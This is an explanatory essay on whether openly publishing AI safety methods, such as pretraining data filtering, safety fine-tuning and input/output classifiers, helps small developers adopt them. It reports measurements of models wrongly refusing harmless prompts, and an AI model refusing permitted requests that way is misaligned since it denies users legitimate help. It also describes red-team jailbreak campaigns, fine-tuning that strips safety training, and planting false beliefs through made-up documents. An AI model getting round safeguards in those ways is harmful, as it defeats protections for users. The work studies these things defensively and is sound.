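# Whether Publishing AI Safety Methods Openly Helps Under-Resourced Developers Adopt Them

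## Published methods, adoption and developers with few resources

AI safety methods are techniques, tests and procedures for reducing harm from AI systems. Some act on the model itself, such as removing dangerous material from its training data or training it to refuse certain requests. Others work outside the model, such as adding a guard model, which is a separate model that checks what users type and what the main model answers. AI companies, universities and government institutes publish many such methods, often assuming that developers with little money or few specialists will use them. Adoption means putting a method into use in a real system and keeping it working. Reading a paper, downloading its code or citing it does not count as adoption.

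The usual argument that publishing helps comes from the economics of ideas. A safety method takes far more work to invent than to copy, so publishing it should most help developers who could not have invented it. Romer (1990) gave the general form of this reasoning in *Endogenous Technological Change*. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Romer calls such a design nonrival because one firm's use of it does not limit another's.

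People who build AI tools make the same case. In February 2025 a group of technology companies and philanthropies backed the launch of ROOST, a non-profit that makes open safety tools. Yacine Jernite, who works at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, wrote in a post about the launch, *ROOST*, that small-scale developers often lack the resources to create safety tools from scratch. Jernite argued that open alternatives could lower or remove that barrier. Mozilla's post, also titled *ROOST*, said that many startups, non-profits and governments lack even the most basic safety tools that large technology companies have.

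Romer also contrasts a design with a human skill, such as the ability to add. Training the second person to add costs as much as training the first. A published safety method is a design, but knowing how to use it is a skill, so the argument that copying costs little applies only to the method itself.

### Who the developers are and what they can use

An under-resourced developer is a company, non-profit, university group or individual that builds or adapts AI models without the money, computing power or specialist staff that a safety method requires. Whether a developer is under-resourced depends on the method, so a ten-person company may have plenty of money for a content filter but far too little to clean the data for a large model.

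The safety methods a developer can use depend on how much of the model it controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates safeguards built into a model during development from those that monitor and control it in deployment. It also describes a range of access, from models that outsiders can reach only through an app or a programming interface to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

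| Developer | Methods within reach | Methods out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Startup calling a hosted model | Filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of its own users, human review, limits on what an AI agent may do | Filtering pretraining data; changing the model, unless the provider sells fine-tuning |
| Startup adapting an open-weight model | All of the above, plus safety fine-tuning and monitors that read the model's internal computations | Filtering the original model's pretraining data |
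| Small organisation training its own model | In principle everything, including filtering pretraining data | Whatever it cannot afford |
| University or non-profit group | The same as a startup or a small trainer, depending on whether it adapts or trains | Monitoring of use, if it releases weights and runs no service |
| Hobbyist | Filtering the fine-tuning data, keeping the original model's refusals, writing a model card | Pretraining work; control over a model after uploading it |

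Developers' positions differ most at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that developers make critical safety decisions during pretraining and data curation, as well as during later training on human feedback. A startup that builds on an existing model inherits those decisions. It can pick a different model, but it cannot remove virology papers from the data a model has already learned from. Even a clear new paper on pretraining filters therefore does not help the startup directly.

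François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models come with some built-in safety mechanisms, such as content filters, when developers reach them through a programming interface. A startup that moves from a hosted model to an open-weight one can retrain it, but often loses those filters and has more safety work to do itself. Developers who can use the most published methods may therefore start with the fewest safeguards.

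Research groups and hobbyists also differ from companies in that many of them release a model but never run a service, so they have little use for methods of monitoring users. *If open source is to win, it must go public* describes open models as often being research artefacts rather than systems ready for deployment. According to *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a position paper on child sexual abuse material, safety efforts typically target industry providers, while the people who build on their models may lack the resources, incentives or oversight to keep the original safeguards. Publication might fix a lack of resources, but it is hard to see how it would give hobbyists an incentive.

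### Five levels of publication, three of adoption

Open publication means making a method available to anyone, but what the developer receives varies a great deal.

1. A paper describes the method and its results. The developer has to write the code, find the data and choose the settings, and some of the authors' know-how may never have reached the page.
2. With code, the developer can run the procedure, given data, computing power and someone able to fit it to another system.
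3. Data or weights hand over the product of the expensive work. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an open-weight guard model partly for developers without enough samples to train a good classifier of their own. They still have to run it.
4. A maintained tool comes with people who fix faults, update it and write instructions. The developer installs and configures it.
5. A hosted service does the work on the provider's machines. The developer sends text and gets a verdict back, as with the moderation service of the French company Mistral, which François and colleagues list among closed tools that can protect open models.

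A hosted service barely counts as "open", since the provider may keep the method secret and can change the service, raise its price or withdraw it. Across the whole list, the less a developer has to supply, the more it depends on choices that someone else made. Jernite warns that off-the-shelf tools might not suit a small developer's specific needs. An opinion piece, Tech Policy Press' *ROOST reminds us why open source tools matter*, raises the concern that small developers and non-profits may lack the resources or expertise to adapt open tools. If both are right, a free and open tool can still be unusable for the people it was made for.

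Adoption also has three levels. A method is *documented* when the developer reports using it in a model card or policy. It is *deployed* when it runs in the real system or has shaped the released weights. It is *shown to work* when someone has tested it in that system and found that it reduces the intended harm without an unacceptable loss of usefulness.

A developer can reach one of these levels without reaching another. Documentation is the easiest level for an outsider to observe, but it is the weakest evidence of a working safeguard. A two-person company may run a good filter and never write about it, so a count of model cards would miss the filter. Another company may describe a filter that it switched off months ago because users complained.

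### From paper to safeguard

To turn a published method into a working safeguard, a developer has to hear of it, understand it, judge it worthwhile, implement it, test it and maintain it.

Suppose three people run a homework tutor for teenagers on an open-weight model. OpenAI published a set of safety policies with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The policies cover six subjects, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges, and are written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's guard model. This is a generous form of publication, since the model's weights are free and the rules are already written.

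Someone at the company first has to come across the release, though nobody there has the job of following AI safety. That person then has to understand that the guard model classifies messages by a written policy, and that a vague policy makes the filtering imprecise. OpenAI says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, because the work takes both subject expertise and deep knowledge of AI.

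The developer then has to judge whether the method is worth its safety tax, meaning the money, computing power, time or usefulness they give up to use it. Bengio and colleagues note that content filters need extra computing power. OpenAI recommends its guard model for cases where speed matters less than high-quality, explainable labels. An AI tutor may not be such a case, because a pupil is waiting for each reply.

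If the three go ahead, they must run the guard model and decide whether to block a flagged message, soften the answer or alert a parent. OpenAI leaves that choice to developers. To test the filter, they then need correctly labelled examples from the company's own pupils, so that they can count both the dangerous messages it misses and the biology questions it wrongly blocks. They also have to keep maintaining the filter, because slang changes and the company moves to newer models, and a filter that passed its test in March may be failing by September.

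Most developers can drop out of a chain like this even if no single step is very hard. If four in five of those who reach each step complete it, the share that completes all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a single improvement, such as better code, may change the final share less than its makers hope, because it raises the odds at only one step.

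### Why equal access need not give equal use

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, offer a reason why two firms can get different things out of the same publication. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argue that it depends largely on what the firm's people already know. One of their illustrations is a study of students learning the programming language LISP. Students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively, in part because they better appreciated what the programming concepts meant.

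Two of Cohen and Levinthal's further arguments apply directly to small developers. First, they think hiring a specialist or consultant helps only up to a point, because much of the knowledge needed to apply an outside idea is about the firm itself and comes only with experience there. Second, they argue that one well-informed employee is not enough if colleagues cannot follow what that person tells them.

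The other argument concerns what they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in its knowledge of a fast-moving field may not notice signs that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to start again. Meanwhile the cost of catching up grows. The firm needs some absorptive capacity to see what more of it would be worth. A startup that looked at safety methods and decided they weren't worth adopting might therefore be unable to tell whether its judgement was sound or a result of knowing too little.

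Cohen and Levinthal tested part of this theory on data covering 1,719 business units of American manufacturing firms in the mid-1970s. If firms do research partly to be able to learn, their research spending should respond more strongly to useful outside knowledge when that knowledge is hard to absorb. The results largely matched this prediction. Research spending rose more with the relevance of basic sciences, whose results are less tailored to a firm's needs, than with the relevance of applied sciences. This supports the idea that learning costs money and that firms behave accordingly. However, the study did not measure adoption, and a manufacturer with its own laboratory is very different from a three-person team with a tutoring app.

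The theory still gives usable predictions. Cohen and Levinthal expect an innovation fully built into equipment to spread faster than one that requires expertise from its users, which would favour maintained tools and hosted services over papers. They also expect a firm to learn things close to its daily work almost as a by-product, but to need a dedicated effort for things far from it. A startup that already fine-tunes models should therefore find safety fine-tuning fairly easy to learn, but learning to test whether its model helps with biological weapons would probably take a dedicated effort.

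Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, treat imitation as an investment. In their model of countries catching up with the technological frontier, the gain from imitation is μ(Ā − A), where Ā is productivity at the frontier, A is the country's own productivity and μ is the intensity of its imitation. A wider gap leaves more to copy, but μ may fall as the gap widens, because catching up from further behind takes more skilled people. When absorptive capacity is low enough, they argue, more outside knowledge may not even strengthen the incentive to start building that capacity. If developers resemble countries in this respect, publishing many methods would mostly help those already near the frontier.

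AI coding agents can supply some of the missing skill. *If open source is to win, it must go public* acknowledges that these agents can substantially speed up the work of small open-source projects, but notes that access to the best ones is restricted. An agent could plausibly write the tutoring company's filter and much of its test. But somebody still has to know that such a filter exists, or think to ask, and then decide that it is worth the delay.

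### What would have happened anyway

To judge what publication achieved, an evaluator has to estimate what the developers using a published method would have done if nobody had published it. Even a perfect count of those developers would not show this. Without the free guard model, the tutoring company might have bought a commercial filter, written a crude list of banned words, switched to a hosted model with built-in filters, or done nothing, and publication deserves a different amount of credit in each case.

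Suppose that 30 of 100 small developers run a published filter and that 20 of those 30 would otherwise have had one just as good. Publication then added only ten working safeguards, so counting all 30 users would overstate its effect. (Bengio and colleagues apply the same logic to harm with the term "marginal risk", which is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.) Counting direct users can also understate the effect. If a large provider reads a paper and builds the method into its hosted model, thousands of startups may benefit from a publication they have never heard of, and the count would omit them.

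Comparing developers who adopt safety methods with those who don't does not isolate the methods' effect. Adopters probably had more skilled staff and cared more about safety to begin with, so their systems might have been safer regardless. Comparing the years before and after a release does not isolate the effect either, because models, laws and customers' demands change over the same period.

A randomised study would deal with this, but it would be hard to run. Once a method is published, developers in the control group could find it with a search. Withholding a safety method from some developers would be hard to defend if their users might come to harm. The researchers would also need access to private systems for long enough to see whether the safeguards lasted, and enough developers to detect a difference in harms that may be rare. A funder could more easily offer randomly chosen developers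 help with a method that is already public, but that would measure the effect of the help, not of publication.

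## What a published safety method contains and what it leaves out

A developer who wants to copy a safety method usually starts from the paper, which is sometimes not enough. The company with the best version may never have published it. A published account may omit the settings, quantities or data that made the method work. Its authors may also know things they never thought to write down or were unable to. The first problem requires the company to publish, the second requires authors to report more, and the third requires people who know the method to spend time with people who don't.

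### Research that stays inside companies

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that leading AI companies keep some of their safety research internal. Its author, then in a training programme for safety researchers, searched for the companies' publication policies and questioned current and former staff.

Most of the testimony concerns OpenAI. In a July 2025 post about the company, Calvin French-Owen wrote that most of its safety work is unpublished and that it should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) is published, but that colleagues in the same position might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks.

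French-Owen and Gao may both be right. French-Owen saw more of the company's effort going into practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. If the company doesn't publish that work, a small company with a chatbot can't read the research it would most want.

For Google DeepMind, the essay's author relies on an April 2025 Financial Times article by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris. They reported that the company had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told them that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival ones. These rules apply to AI research generally, so they are evidence of commercial review but don't show how much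 safety work it stops. Two Anthropic researchers gave the essay's author a milder account of their own company. They said staff are largely free to publish, but teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it, and some results stay inside the company.

The author uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding research for commercial gain, and suggests several motives. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe supplier. It may expect stricter laws and prefer that its competitors struggle to comply. If a technique works but costs too much to use, publishing it may lead people to ask why the company's own products lack it. As a precedent, the author cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people from the self-driving car industry described safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage.

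One reader objected in the comments that customers pay for protection against everyday failures. The reader argued that customers have little reason to reward a supplier for making a catastrophe less likely, because it would harm them whichever supplier they had chosen. If so, companies have the strongest reason to keep secret the ordinary safeguards that small developers need.

Much of the work probably goes unpublished for more mundane reasons. A team rushing towards the next release may not have time to write a good paper, and researchers may think small engineering improvements too minor to write up. Some results would help attackers, such as a working way around a released model's safeguards, and others would help competitors build more capable systems. The author is confident that companies keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why, accepts that benign explanations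 may well be enough, and warns that parts of the essay are speculative. This level of confidence seems about right, because the evidence is testimony from a handful of people, several of them unnamed, with no figures on how much research any company holds back.

Leaving details out of a paper can hurt small developers even when the reasons are innocent. A large company's safety team can rediscover a dozen minor improvements that nobody wrote up, but a three-person team with a tutoring app probably can't. The small team won't hear about the improvements in conversation either. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help laboratories in the same place.

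Companies can also share research with one another without publishing it. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promised to share its approach to detecting conversations about nuclear weapons with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the most advanced AI companies. Anthropic hoped that any developer could use the partnership as a blueprint, but a startup is unlikely to belong to the Forum.

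### A filter that its authors documented well

Pretraining data filtering, which removes dangerous material before a model can learn from it, shows how much a good publication can contain. Its appeal is durability. Safety training applied later often leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, and an attacker can undo that training with a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for biology that might be relevant to weapons. The team came from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They built the filter in two stages, starting from biology papers that experts had collected for WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons.

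1. **A list of terms.** A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of these papers. After a second check and a test of how often each term turned up in harmless biology, 6,178 terms remained. A computer searches every training document for them and keeps any document with fewer than two matches. More than 90 per cent of documents pass here.
2. **A classifier.** The rest go to ModernBERT, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores how likely a document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter discards documents above a chosen threshold.

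The term search takes little compute but is imprecise. On a test set that included web pages, it flagged 98 per cent of the target documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. A classifier then picks out the harmless ones. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* explains that because the classifier is small and processes less than a tenth of the data, no large language model has to process the whole collection.

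The team then trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed all documents flagged by the term search, 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents.

On a version of WMDP-Bio without its easily guessed questions, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the strictly filtered model scored 35 per cent, where guessing would score 25. In a harder format that prevents the model from comparing the answers, the unfiltered model scored 36 per cent and the filtered model scored 24 per cent, which is about chance. Their averages over four general tests were nearly the same, at 56.1 per cent for the unfiltered model and 55.5 per cent for the filtered one.

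O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the same kind of biology papers. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best protections added after training could withstand. But filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, where a search tool would put it. The models tested were also rather weak and had no chat training, and the questions covered a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

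The full two-stage filter used only 0.83 per cent of the computing needed to train one model, but that still took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The project's pretraining ran under a computing contract worth $476,000, so the filter is a small added expense only for a developer who already planned to train a model.

With the paper, the team released its filtering and testing code and a large set of models, including partly trained ones. The paper also gives settings that a reader would struggle to guess. The classifier's threshold is 0.0105, so the filter discards even a document that the classifier scores as just over 1 per cent likely to be a problem. A newcomer would probably try 0.5 first, but the team found that 0.5 removed only 2 per cent of documents in the final stage of training, compared with 5 per cent at 0.0105. Without the published threshold, a competent reader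 could build a much weaker filter and not notice.

Even this publication leaves out the filtered pretraining data, which O'Brien and colleagues withheld as a precaution. A developer also needs labelled examples of the unwanted knowledge to use the method. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from the makers of WMDP, who reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. The WMDP team asks users to apply for the biology papers and did not share its own keyword list. A developer who wanted to filter chemistry, or text in Hindi, would need a new labelled collection before most of the released code was useful.

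### The conflicting result from gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight language models, but with little apparent effect. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, for which the company had not cut back biology data in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests, but the two scored about the same, and the team concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite this as a case of ineffective filtering.

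| | O'Brien and colleagues | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 6,178 terms, with a classifier in some versions | Filters reused from GPT-4o, an earlier model |
| Amount removed | 8.42% of pretraining documents in the strictest version | About half of several biology datasets, with no overall figure |
| Computing used for filtering | Up to 0.83% of training | No figure |
| Comparison | Same design and amount of training, without the filter | A different model, o4-mini |

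The two teams' results on filtering do not contradict each other. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. A model trained on half of a large collection of papers can still learn most of what the papers have in common, so their comparison mainly tests halving the data. The comparison is also loose because gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products, and other differences in training could have hidden an effect. The result suggests that a mild filter may achieve little, but it provides almost no evidence about a strict one.

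Someone outside OpenAI can't take the analysis much further, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the pretraining filter in one sentence, which says that the filter mainly targeted hazardous biosecurity knowledge and came from GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues suspect that filtering is sensitive to how a developer implements it. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data a developer removed or how much computing the filtering took. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several leading developers that mention filtering and found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they judged success. In the November 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper described the same lack of consistent reporting across popular open-weight models.

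Developers have some reason to withhold details, since an attacker could use a list of removed documents to find out what to collect and train on. But that risk cannot justify leaving out the percentage of documents removed or the amount of computing used. O'Brien and colleagues published both while withholding the material they thought was risky.

Other work suggests that filtering can work, at least for knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. On a test of harmful capabilities, accuracy above random guessing fell by a third, and the models kept their useful abilities. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, welcomed these results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*.

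A paper can also omit something because nobody knows it yet. Developers of biological models began filtering their training data before anyone had tested how well filtering in such models resists tampering, or how that resistance changes with model size. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genetic model Evo 2 excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

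Later results have also narrowed the claim for language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. However, filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger ones.

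The newest evidence on durability is less encouraging. *DETER* (2026) removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) resisted 300 million tokens of further training, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the models differ, and *DETER* measured how well they predict medical text while *Deep Ignorance* measured how well they answer biology questions. Still, a developer who had read only the 2025 paper would now have good reason to be less confident that filtering is durable.

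### Know-how that is hard to write down

Even if a company published every detail of a safety method, including the thresholds, a reader might still fail to apply it for lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down and usually pass on by working together. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this problem for nuclear weapons in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). It compares the cases of the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia to explain why the United States shared technology for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure with some rivals and withheld it from others.

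The best-known example of this technology is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early locks were fairly simple, so in the 1960s American officials could tell their Soviet counterparts the general idea, and Soviet engineers could work out their own version. Later locks were more complex and sat deep inside the weapon. To help another country fit one, engineers would have to meet repeatedly and discuss details of weapon design that both governments wanted to keep secret.

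Ding argues that sharing complex technology requires established relationships between the two sides' engineers, as well as political will. American and Russian weapons scientists built such relationships in the 1990s. The United States had much weaker ties with weapons scientists in China and Pakistan, and did not give either country its advanced locks. With only four cases and the same donor in each, it is hard to separate the effect of these ties from that of politics. The collapse of the Soviet Union, for instance, gave Washington an unusually urgent reason to help.

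Ding extends the argument to AI, suggesting that a country could share a simple safety technique by describing the concept, while a complex one would need sustained contact between researchers. By that standard, the idea behind pretraining filtering is simple, since one sentence conveys it, but a filter that works is closer to a complex technique.

Sharing is easier for AI than it was in the nuclear cases, for two reasons. First, anyone with suitable hardware can copy a filter's code and run it, whereas a lock still has to be built from its drawing. The code also includes many small decisions that its developers might never have thought to explain. Second, much of the difficulty in the nuclear cases came from secrecy, because an engineer who explained too much could reveal how a weapon worked. Researchers who publish a safety method openly can answer questions about it freely. Companies do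 guard commercial secrets, which gives them a reason not to publish a method, but this has little to do with whether people can learn one that is already public.

However, published code does not include everything another team needs to make a method work, as O'Brien and colleagues found. Anthropic had published a successful small-scale demonstration of changing what a model believes by training it on made-up documents. O'Brien and colleagues hoped to strengthen the *Deep Ignorance* filter similarly by teaching models false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP biology papers in two versions, one subtly wrong and the other wildly wrong, and mixed them into the last stage of training. The false papers brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

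The team suspects that its process for producing the documents was too unstructured to plant a coherent false belief, and that the models learned tricks for answering the test. A conversation with Anthropic's researchers might have prevented the first problem. But the team was also using the method for a new purpose and at a larger scale, so the method may not work under those conditions. The team members were specialists with a large computing budget, yet they did not produce a working safeguard from the published description. They did report the failure, which may help a smaller group avoid repeating it.

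A small developer is most likely to need the knowledge a paper leaves out when adapting a method to its own system. The code for a filter runs the same way on any data, but somebody has to notice that the threshold is wrong for a new language, or that a good test score comes from guessing. Talking to the authors would help, and *Deep Ignorance* lists email addresses for Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper on its first page. But they can answer only so many messages, and a developer has to understand the method fairly well to know what to ask.

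## What it costs to put a published method to work

The cost of a safety method over a year has four parts. Research, R, is the work of finding a method that works. Fixed implementation, F, covers the engineers, data, integration and testing that a developer pays for however many people use the product. The running cost, c, is what each use adds, such as the computing needed to check one message, so N uses cost cN. Lost usefulness, U, is the value of whatever the safeguard makes worse, such as harmless questions that it blocks. The total is:

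R + F + cN + U

Publication removes most of the research cost, R, although a developer may have to redo some of the research if the paper omits an important setting. The rest is the method's safety tax, F + cN + U, where F is the fixed cost of adopting the method, c is the cost of running it once, N is the number of uses, and U is the loss in usefulness, such as from blocking harmless messages. Per use, the tax is F/N + c + U/N. Two developers who run the same classifier on similar hardware have about the same c, and about the same U/N if it blocks the same share of their harmless messages. But if one has a thousandth of the other's traffic and the same F, the smaller developer's F/N is a thousand times higher.

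### One classifier at two companies

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A five-person startup handles 1 million messages a year, and a large company handles 1 billion. Both want the same classifier, which cost $2 million to invent.

For either company, F is $60,000: $20,000 to write the code, $25,000 for labelled training data and $15,000 for integration and testing. Checking a message costs a tenth of a cent. The classifier wrongly blocks one harmless message in 1,000, and each wrong block costs 50 cents in lost business.

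The startup pays $60,000 + $1,000 + $500 = $61,500, or 6.15 cents per message. The large company pays $60,000 + $1,000,000 + $500,000 = $1,560,000, or about 0.16 cents per message. If both earn 20 cents per message, the classifier costs the startup 31 per cent of its revenue and the large company 0.8 per cent.

Publication still helped the startup more. If each company had needed to invent the classifier itself, the startup would have paid 34 times as much and the large company a little over twice as much. But almost all of the startup's remaining cost is F. A real large company would probably have a higher F, because it has more languages and older systems to deal with, but even with an F of $600,000, its F/N would be a hundredth of the startup's.

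Free code, a hosted service and a subsidy each change a different part of the bill:

| Arrangement | Startup, total | Startup, per message | Large company, total | Large company, per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | $61,500 | 6.15¢ | $1,560,000 | 0.16¢ |
| Free code | $41,500 | 4.15¢ | $1,540,000 | 0.15¢ |
| Hosted service | $18,500 | 1.85¢ | $3,515,000 | 0.35¢ |
| Subsidy: free computing for the classifier | $60,500 | 6.05¢ | $560,000 | 0.06¢ |
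| Subsidy: $30,000 towards staff | $31,500 | 3.15¢ | $1,530,000 | 0.15¢ |

Free code saves the startup $20,000, about a third of its bill, but it still has to pay for data, integration and testing. (A free guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard would also save it most of the training data.)

The provider of a hosted service pays for the code and training data once and recovers the money by charging all its customers a higher price per message, here 0.3 cents. The startup's F falls to $15,000. Hosting is cheaper than building from the paper when 15,000 + 0.003N is less than 60,000 + 0.001N, that is, below 22.5 million messages a year. The large company would lose money by switching.

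A subsidy shifts part of the cost to someone else, so its effect depends on which part it covers. Free computing saves this startup only $1,000 because it has so few messages to check, while help with staff costs halves its bill. The comparison would be different for a method whose fixed cost is mostly computing, such as the pretraining filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

None of these arrangements lowers U. A hosted classifier may raise it, because the startup can't retrain the provider's model on its own users' questions.

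### Safety fine-tuning and lost reasoning

Researchers often publish a safety method's computing time and benchmark scores, but rarely the engineers' hours. The Frontier Model Forum says in its report on safeguards only that implementation requirements vary significantly in time and resources. Real figures therefore exist for parts of c and U, but estimates of F are mostly guesswork.

Safety fine-tuning trains an existing model on examples of refusing harmful requests. It shows how large U can be even when the computing is cheap. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They use "safety tax" to mean only the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training, which is narrower than the meaning used above.

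Their main test used s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it separately on two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, one with the same short reasoning before every refusal and one, sampled from a dataset called SafeChain, with long reasoning. They then measured its accuracy on three maths and science tests and the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

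| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe on this test, but it reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered its accuracy by 7 points and left it answering almost a third of the harmful questions. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test by 8 points and the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent, so a developer could lose accuracy there without making the model any safer.

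The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or at most two chip-hours. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, that is about $10. A small developer could easily afford this, but the loss in the model's performance could still make the method impractical. A homework tutor that solves half as many maths problems, for example, has lost much of its value.

Later methods reduce this loss. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, suspected that models lose reasoning ability partly because they learn refusals from text a different model wrote, so they had each model write its own refusals. They told the model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the responses a guard model judged safe, and fine-tuned the model on those responses and its ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

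Lee and colleagues' method cut harmful responses on one benchmark from 38 to 10 per cent in a model with 4 billion parameters, and raised its average reasoning accuracy from 74.5 to 77.2 per cent. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reasoning accuracy fell by a point and harmful responses stayed at 40 per cent. The whole process took about three hours for that model on two H100 chips, compared with 21 hours for a form of reinforcement learning that gave a worse safety score. Lee and colleagues released their code, models and data. The method relies on the model having already learned something about safety in earlier training, and the team tested it only on single prompts, not on long conversations.

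Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tackle the loss during training. At each step they calculate two gradients, g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning, which give the directions for changing the model's parameters. If the two conflict, so that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, they replace g_s with:

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

This removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. For small steps, the remaining safety update then leaves reasoning roughly unchanged.

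On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44 to 93 per cent, while average performance on maths, coding and knowledge tests fell by less than a point. However, wrongful refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.7 to 47.7 per cent, which a developer who checked only the maths scores would have missed. Extra training on harmless prompts that look harmful reduced these refusals to 22.3 per cent. The maths, coding and knowledge results appear to come from the version without this extra training, because its safety scores match.

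The method also needs more equipment than ordinary fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues used eight H200 chips for the smaller models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o grading responses, and 1,024 Ascend chips for a model with 671 billion parameters.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their cheaper successor

Classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs don't affect its reasoning, but they make the model more expensive to run and block some harmless requests. Anthropic has published figures on both drawbacks for two generations of one classifier design.

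In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. They used a language model without refusal training to write example requests and answers for each category. They then translated and paraphrased these examples and added known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Finally, they trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check the protected model's answer as it is written, so that the system can stop an answer partway through.

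The team invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical for normal use. A later version blocked over 95 per cent of the jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

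A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut both costs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first had a single classifier read each answer together with its prompt, which catches attackers who ask a model to write in code but takes about 50 per cent more compute than the old classifiers. They then added a linear probe to screen all traffic first. The probe needs little compute because it is little more than a weighted sum of numbers that the model already computes while writing. Only about 5.5 per cent of traffic goes on to the classifier.

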